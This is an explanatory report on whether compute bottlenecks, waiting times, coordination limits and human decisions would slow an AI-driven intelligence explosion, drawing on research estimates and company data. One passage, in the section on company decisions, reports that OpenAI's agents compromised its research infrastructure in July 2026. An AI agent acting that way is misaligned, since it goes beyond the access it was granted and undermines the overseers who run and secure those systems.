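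Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. If they are right, ordinary differences in human ability would speed up progress about as much as unlimited labor could under the manufacturing estimate.

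However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and the comparison may overstate the value of talent. The best researcher in a company can usually get a lot of compute. If every researcher were that good, they couldn't all have that much, and some of the advantage would disappear. Researchers with better judgement do get more out of each experiment, because they choose more informative ones and stop hopeless ones early. The two sides disagree about how far this can go.

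Forethought gives most weight to the argument that such low ceilings are implausible. It finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labor could improve every layer of the software, run smaller tests, invent new approaches and design better experiments. A washing machine factory offers far less scope for such improvements. Chan and colleagues also appeal to intuition. They argue that if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so it would be odd if making them ten times more numerous or faster did little.

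But the CES formula predicts this asymmetry. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labor to a tenth reduces the pace to about a quarter, while increasing labor tenfold raises it to only 2.4 times. So someone can consistently believe that losing most researchers would be a disaster and that adding many more would help only moderately. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and considers that position worth exploring.

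### Does better software buy more experiments?

Even with a fixed supply of chips, a company can run more experiments if its algorithms improve. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of experiments would therefore grow along with the amount of AI labor. Forethought thinks this removes the assumption on which the whole objection rests.

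A sceptic can reply that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which grow with the largest training run. A better algorithm also makes the company's next model more capable, so researchers need a more capable test model to learn about it. If each test must use 1% of the chips used in the final run, better algorithms don't change how many tests the company can run on its chips.

Forethought answers that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world can now run far fewer of these experiments, yet software progress hasn't slowed. But far more people now work on AI, which may have compensated for the loss. A single company may also have kept its number of near-frontier experiments steady by spending more on research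 as its training runs grew, even while the worldwide number fell.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, and ran the analysis both ways. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average wages, the amount of compute used and its rental price.

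They then looked at how the companies responded to prices. A company that minimizes its costs will satisfy

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. The more a company's compute per employee responds to relative prices, the higher its σ.

With raw compute as the input, σ comes out at 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. For the other version, Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

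E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the largest, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would add nothing without extra experiments.

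The answers are opposite because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that compute took a growing share of their spending, as happens when one input can replace another. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to an employee. Experiments still took a growing share of spending, as happens when buyers can't easily replace an input with something else.

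Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Estimate of σ | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the σ estimate of 0.89 is an important exception because it would make labor and compute mild complements. If better software makes experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental prices suggest, so the same purchases imply less substitution. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still put the ceiling at around 300 times the original speed.

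The near-frontier estimate is also less precise than it looks. Allowing for errors in the underlying data, its standard error is about 0.42, so the data can't rule out a σ of 0.7. Unlimited labor would add nothing if σ were 0, but would make progress about five times as fast if σ were 0.7.

### How much depends on one ratio

The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company in every year. The ratio comes from a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption keeps it constant for the whole decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

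The assumption also puts the same number on both sides of the near-frontier regression, which explains research compute per employee partly by training compute. Research compute is assumed to be training compute divided by three. This overlap is part of the reason the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. It also makes the estimate of σ depend entirely on headcounts. In effect, the regression tests whether companies with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute. They didn't, so the estimate of σ is near zero.

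This also weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't change its estimate. But with training compute on both sides of the equation, the estimate was almost certain to change either way.

OpenAI's known spending doesn't confirm the one-third ratio. The Information's figures come to about $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training compute in 2024. The dataset instead estimates research compute as a third of the total compute of the notable models each company has released. For OpenAI, that is only about $30 million worth. This gap wouldn't bias σ if it were the same every year, but it suggests that most of what OpenAI counted as training wasn't the final training of released models. Some of it may have been experiments, in which case the true ratio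 of experiments to final training runs is far higher than a third.

Growth rates are a little more reassuring because they are consistent with a stable ratio. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, while the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. However, total spending doesn't separate experiments from training, and a dollar buys more computation each year. If Forethought is right that near-frontier experiments became scarcer as they became more expensive, and this happened inside companies as well as worldwide, the true σ is higher than Whitfill and Wu's estimate.

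Their conclusions about an explosion also depend on what better software does to experiments. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

L is research labor, including AI, and F is the CES function. θ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Once AI can do all the research, L grows with A. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ > 1, which is plausible. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only when φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

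But they hold K fixed. If better algorithms multiply effective research compute as much as they multiply AI labor, both inputs grow in proportion to A, and the easier condition applies whatever σ is. This doesn't work in the near-frontier version, because better algorithms improve experiments and final training runs equally, so the gains cancel out. The value of σ therefore matters much less than whether the experiments researchers need keep growing with the frontier. A company could avoid that growth for a while by keeping its models at about the same level of ability and making them cheaper to train and run, then using the larger AI workforce to attempt bigger advances.

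AI could also get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers will be no better at this than people. If AI raised x tenfold, the benefit would be the same as running ten times as many near-frontier experiments.

### Can small tests find large improvements?

Whether x can rise that far depends on how algorithms behave at different scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they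 made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

They then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Two changes improved efficiency more at larger scales. One was the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the total efficiency gain was about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

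Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Together, three improvements that help at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson attributes gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and perhaps 99% of all historical gains, to advances that need large scale.

These results matter for the ceiling calculations, which multiply today's pace of software progress. If much of that progress came from algorithms that became more valuable as training runs grew, it would slow when compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a modified Transformer that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary one, but whose efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as training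 compute grows. With compute fixed, AI labor would have to make up for the loss of such gains before it could raise progress above today's pace.

The evidence has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from tiny models to runs many thousands of times larger, so small errors in the measured trends can change their totals substantially. Both studies also depend largely on a single event, the introduction of the Transformer, which along with its derivatives accounts for nearly all the large-scale advances Josephson could find. Neither study covers reinforcement learning or other training that follows pretraining (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text). These later methods have contributed much of the recent progress, and their need for compute may be quite different.

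Even when an improvement helps mainly at large scale, researchers may be able to discover it at a smaller scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. However, the other half may include the most important innovations. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

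The Transformer's history suggests that small experiments can reveal important improvements. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017, which is small by current standards. They could also see its advantage growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters because they compared trends across several sizes. However, they knew in advance which design would win. A method that harms small models and helps only large ones would be much harder to find, and they say such methods may exist.

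Their other large-scale improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, shows the risk of relying on small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI derived an earlier rule from relatively small models. Within the range they tested, it worked about as well as the better rule that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. At larger scales it did worse, and by 2023 a company still following it would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one using the newer rule. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models, but also to mistakes in counting parameters and setting the learning rate. More careful work might have caught those mistakes without any large runs.

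Josephson gives what may be the best answer to Forethought on small experiments, which is that the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on a few hundred H100s is small compared with a frontier training run but enormous compared with what researchers had a few years ago. So leading companies may find large-scale advances without frontier-sized tests and still need a great deal of compute. On this view, ten years of steady progress doesn't show that companies could manage on fixed hardware, because their "small" experiments kept growing too.

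### Does every route need compute?

The CES formula treats compute as an input that all AI research needs in the same way. Forethought suggests modeling several routes to better AI, only one of which has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, design far better experiments, build better software around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. Each route has its own σ, and a company with abundant labor would choose the route that best suits its situation.

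This is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that progress would stall. Its weakness is that all the routes use the same chips. A model has to run many times to generate its own training data, and testing the software built around a model also takes compute. The route that depends least on compute may also run out of improvements soonest, and the company would then have to return to the others.

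DeepSeek's experience supports both sides. US export controls limited the company's access to advanced chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on better chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's researchers seem to have focused on efficiency because chips were scarce, as Forethought would expect. But Josephson notes that their most important innovations work best at large scale, so DeepSeek made these savings in a training run that was still very large.

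In 2025, Forethought estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defining one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without more hardware. Most of the arguments against an explosion still allow for a much smaller acceleration, which would also be dramatic. In the table of ceiling speeds, even the manufacturing estimate with equal weights lets software progress go up to five times as fast. Extra labor would be almost useless only if σ were near zero for near-frontier experiments and extrapolation did not improve.

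Better evidence would require experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also proposed testing systematically whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones. Nobody appears to have published a trial of random budgets since. In a 2026 paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, Chan and colleagues still call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data.

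AI agents should make such a trial easier. A company can give identical copies of a model the same research problem, vary both the number of copies and the compute for experiments, and measure σ directly. But the result would apply only to problems of the size tested, and checking whether the agents' discoveries still work at frontier scale would require a training run of that size.

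## How much do waiting time and company decisions slow research?

A company can use a million chip-days of compute by running 10,000 chips for 100 days or 100,000 chips for ten. The CES formula treats these as the same input. But a researcher who needs the result before choosing the next experiment waits ten times as long with the smaller cluster. So research can be slow even at a company with plenty of chips, because steps must happen in order or because someone takes a long time to decide what to do next.

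At each step of a training run, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so the steps have to run in order. Trammell calls this property serial depth. Chips can split the arithmetic within a step, or process larger batches so that the run needs fewer steps. But they have to exchange results at every step, and beyond some batch size, more text hardly improves the adjustment. Past that point, extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't make any of them finish sooner.

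That point can be far off. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken over 400 years to train on eight chips, the number used to train the first Transformer. Meta used about 16,000 chips and finished within three months.

A series of experiments also has serial depth. If a test of sparse attention fails, the researcher has to find out why before designing a better version. Trammell points out that a company could not avoid this by testing everything at once, however many chips it was willing to use. A model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

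### A research cycle with a fixed wait

Suppose a researcher tests one version of an idea after another. Each test takes 40 hours of coding over five working days, then a three-day run, then a two-day wait for a manager to approve the next test. The table shows how some hypothetical improvements would change the length of this cycle, in days.

| Change | Coding | Run | Wait for decision | Whole cycle | Speedup |
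|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Coding 10× as fast | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Coding 100× as fast | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 5.05 | 2.0 |
| Coding 10× as fast, half of runs stopped after a day | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Coding 10× as fast, smaller tests that run for a day | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| The same, with decisions in six hours | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 5.7 |

As Amdahl's law predicts, the second tenfold improvement in coding speed saves less than half a day per cycle. Shortening the run, however, speeds up the cycle more once coding is faster. Cutting the run from three days to one would have made the original cycle 1.25 times as fast, but it makes the cycle almost 1.6 times as fast when coding is ten times as fast.

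Smaller tests are useful only if researchers can trust them. If a third of the one-day tests are inconclusive and have to run again for three days, the average cycle gets a day longer and the speedup drops from 2.9 to 2.2. Stopping runs early can also reduce the speedup, when a method that starts badly would have won in the end. AI agents can watch every run around the clock and stop the hopeless ones, but the researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about whether better design and monitoring of experiments would bring small gains or very large ones.

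Faster coding helps much more when the tests don't depend on each other. Suppose the researcher has ten unrelated ideas, codes them one after another and starts each run as soon as its code is ready. The whole set takes 55 days at the original coding speed and ten days at ten times that speed, a speedup of 5.5. The researcher avoids the wait by running up to six tests at once, where previously none overlapped, so the project needs six times as many chips at its busiest.

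Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the data began in January 2025. The company's compute also grew a great deal in that time, and the figure doesn't show whether individual experiments finish sooner.

### Do training runs have to take months?

The longest wait in AI research is for training a new model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Epoch AI estimated from 38 frontier language models that training time has grown by about 40% a year since 2020.

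However, companies choose how long to train. To have the best possible model by a given date, a company can start early and train for longer, or start late with better algorithms and chips. If a run keeps the methods and chips it started with, and these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L ends with effective compute proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach this length around 2027.

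The formula implies that faster software progress makes shorter training runs worthwhile. The best length would be 4.8 months if algorithms improved twice as fast, about two months at five times the pace, and about one month at ten times. The wait for training would therefore shrink somewhat as progress sped up, although a shorter run on the same chips also gives the model less training.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. This rough research note assumes that, if retraining took no time, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, an AI company needs a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. Acceleration then takes only about 20%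 longer, provided that the company can spread training over enough chips.

The delay is greater if full automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In one of Forethought's simulations, an explosion that would take five months without retraining takes ten months if the initial training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100. These figures overstate the effect of waiting, because the version with retraining uses half of its compute for training and only half for research, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research.

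In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the same delay in general terms. Ord defines the generation time as the time taken by one round of AI improving AI. Standard economic models treat this process as continuous, and if returns are high enough, capability in these models becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum above zero, however much AI improves in each round. If each round improves AI by a constant percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential, though perhaps very fast.

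In practice, a minimum time per round matters mainly because it limits the number of rounds in a year. If every gain required a new three-month training run, the 100,000-fold increase in a year that Forethought counts as a software intelligence explosion would take four rounds of 18-fold improvement. With one-month runs, each round would need only a 2.6-fold improvement.

Some loops are faster. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues are less sure. They note that companies can keep improving one model through further training after pretraining, but say nobody knows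 how far this can go.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them, test them, and then start again with what they have learned. A good enough simulator would let them run many of these tests in parallel.

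Trammell calls such aids parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, carry it out simultaneously, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research input is then

min(raw research input, amount that parallelization technology can absorb)

If the available technology lets at most 10,000 researchers work together productively, another 990,000 add nothing. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project, are an attempt to raise this limit.

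What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises. If the limit keeps up with the growth in research input, the usual models of an intelligence explosion still apply. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

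Past data can't settle which of these is right. Trammell believes that a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, the limit on coordination has rarely mattered, and we can learn little from history about where it is. This weakens forecasts that estimate the returns to research from historical growth and apply those estimates to millions of AI researchers.

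Coordination is hard for people partly because the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the team's size, an observation known as Brooks's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends it to teams of people and AI. Four thousand employees form about 8 million pairs, while 200,000 form about 20 billion. No company lets everyone talk to everyone. AI researchers also have advantages over people in coordinating, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the limit.

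Identical copies also have a disadvantage, because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human researchers, but AI researchers are currently much less varied.

Almost nobody has tried to measure the limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and observing when additional agents mostly duplicate work in a fixed time. Past discoveries provide some evidence. Two teams can find two independent improvements at the same time, but if one improvement helps only when the other is in place, they probably have to come in order. Gundlach and colleagues found a gap between the separate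 and combined gains from improvements to language models, which suggests that some were worth more in combination, so researchers might not have found them all at once.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, argues that much faster researchers would greatly accelerate progress even without extra compute. It compares three hypothetical companies with the same total compute, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

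| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

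NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years' worth of thinking in an ordinary year. SlowCorp shows the opposite change, with a smaller staff that has a week to do what takes others a year.

By the post's guess, NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the post's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely slowed but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the first step matters so much more than the second.

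The post considers several explanations. Additional staff become less useful as a company grows, so the post makes SlowCorp only five times smaller than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp 50 times larger. A week may be too short to get anything started, in which case readers can give SlowCorp two weeks. And losing its few best researchers might hurt a company more than gaining many more like them would help.

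The most important explanation is that labor and compute may be complements. If they are, losing labor hurts more than gaining it helps, as the previous section showed. Under the post's assumptions, the difference in staff numbers accounts for a factor of about 3 at each step, and the 50-fold difference in speed raises this to about 160, ignoring quality. With equal weights on labor and compute and ρ = 0, each step changes the pace of progress about 13-fold. At ρ = −0.4, SlowCorp is nearly 40 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only about four times faster than NormalCorp.

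The post replies with a thought experiment about aliens who are 50 times slower than people. NormalCorp would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they would be wrong to assume that faster workers hardly matter. The example raises the question of why returns should start to diminish at exactly human speed. That is a good question for anyone who relies only on intuition, but the aliens would also have some evidence from company budgets. At ρ = −0.4, labor would be so scarce for them that a company dividing its budget efficiently would spend almost 90% of it on staff. Human AI companies spend most of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they are not in the aliens' position.

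The thought experiment also leaves out waiting. If it is taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single training run with 50,000 chips. A real company would have to do the same run in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be split across that many chips. The post tells readers to ignore this difference. But if a run takes three months whatever the company does, researchers who think 50 times as fast have to wait for what feels like twelve and a half years, and in the meantime they can work only on things that don't depend on the result. The 20-fold guess is therefore an estimate of what fast, plentiful and excellent researchers could achieve if steps that must happen in sequence didn't slow them down.

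### How long do company decisions take?

Between one experiment and the next model, people at an AI company have to divide compute among teams, choose which changes go into the main training run, test the resulting model for safety, and approve its use and release. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced in August 2026. That share doesn't measure how long planning takes, because even a decision written in one sentence may keep thousands of chips waiting.

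No AI company appears to have published how long these decisions take or whether AI agents have shortened them. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes slow AI progress, and suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report it. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The small delays that arise when researchers need help are better documented. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped its sessions. The number of posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also fell, and the questions apparently did not move to another channel run by people. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed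 a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

But agents also wait for people. Over six months, OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. If an agent gets stuck just after its user goes home, a task that should take an hour takes until the next morning.

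Faster work can also make the remaining decisions harder. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, so someone has to turn more of them down. Automated code review may shorten the wait for one kind of check. In a retrospective test, a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai, which would help but not replace other checks. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that allocating resources better would bring minimal gains, because companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. The interviewee who expected AI workers to coordinate far better than people disagreed.

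OpenAI has published data on how a safety decision changed its use of research compute. In July 2026, it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used in training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads it analyzed. Compute for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

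The chips stayed in use during the restrictions, and researchers found other experiments to run. But work on the most capable model had to wait, and experiments on weaker models may not have been a good substitute. Such restrictions can delay a company's most important project by weeks even if few chip-days are lost.

Release dates are weak evidence of how long approval takes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A company can prepare several models at once, so two months between releases doesn't mean that training, testing and approving a model takes two months. Anthropic's research staff were also using Mythos Preview before its release, since the company surveyed them in March about their productivity with it. Any delay after that point held up customers but didn't stop Anthropic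 from using the model in its AI research.

Approval for internal use can delay that loop. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before companies use new systems internally, and limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. A fixed wait would cause a proportionally larger delay as the other steps got faster. A four-week evaluation would lengthen a three-month training cycle by about a third, but nearly double a one-month cycle.

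## Which research work do people still have to do?

A company can shorten the wait for an approval by changing its own rules. It has less control over work that AI does badly, because people have to keep doing that work until the models improve. The main candidates for such work are choosing what to try, judging whether it worked, and producing the data that models learn from.

### Choosing what to try

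*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI built to find out whether AI can make a discovery by itself. An agent has to invent a better method of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from tasks and feedback. Its method is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen that paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (about four months on one chip), a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

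Neither came close to SDPO. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. GPT-5.6 Sol made some improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had learned in training. On a generous count, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but its method also made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. In Anthropic's earlier test of research taste, models often picked a better next step than a researcher who had taken a detour. InnovationEval requires a long series of such choices, with nobody to correct the agent when it goes wrong.

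Besides lacking ideas, the models struggled to implement an existing one. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So researchers can't yet assume that an agent given a good idea will carry it out well, or keep going when the first results are discouraging.

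The comparison is hard on the agents in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas researchers try don't work. A typical researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to beat a strong method might also fail. InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, so it can't show how far agents are behind an average researcher.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. At first they could borrow known techniques, and each 1% improvement took about $200 worth of labor. Later they had to invent more of the improvements themselves. METR calculated from interviews with two leading contributors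 and an AI model's estimates that a 1% improvement now takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

METR then let six AI models work on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on chips and running the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvement beyond random variation between runs. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have improved it by about 4%.

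METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and people would achieve more on a larger one. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, so doubling their budget adds little. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which changed the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt and particularly liked a faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

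The human contributors, by contrast, spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once they had a good idea, they could usually implement it fast, in one case within ten minutes. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is believable for a contest in which each of the two had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, but it is weak evidence about companies whose experiments can cost millions.

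The estimate that people spend $2,500 per 1% improvement is very uncertain. If the cost is $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises from $3,300 to $14,400, and if it is $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR's figure leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas, which is a lot compared with the 1,650 hours METR estimates for everyone's work on the whole contest. The true human cost is therefore probably higher than $2,500, which would make the agents look better. METR also started the agents from a record that already contained some AI-made improvements, so they had fewer easy ones left to find.

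The models in METR's study are no longer the best. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. InnovationEval tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they also did poorly at finding new ideas. Neither study measured what a good researcher can do with an agent's help, which is how companies mostly use agents.

### What does it mean that Claude leads a quarter of the work?

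By contrast, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, puts the figure for March at 1%.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work on the scale that Epoch AI uses for its list of research tasks. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. According to KSL, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

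This is compatible with the poor results on InnovationEval, because a person who makes a high-level request has already chosen what to try. A researcher who asks Claude to test sparse attention at three model sizes has picked the idea and roughly how to test it, and Claude can then lead the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

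The 26% figure calls for some caution because models are rating the contribution of models, on a scale that leaves much to judgment. A constant bias couldn't explain such a steep rise, but the cutoff between levels could exaggerate it. If Claude went from slightly below level 4 to slightly above it on many tasks, the share of tasks it leads would jump even though its contribution had grown only a little.

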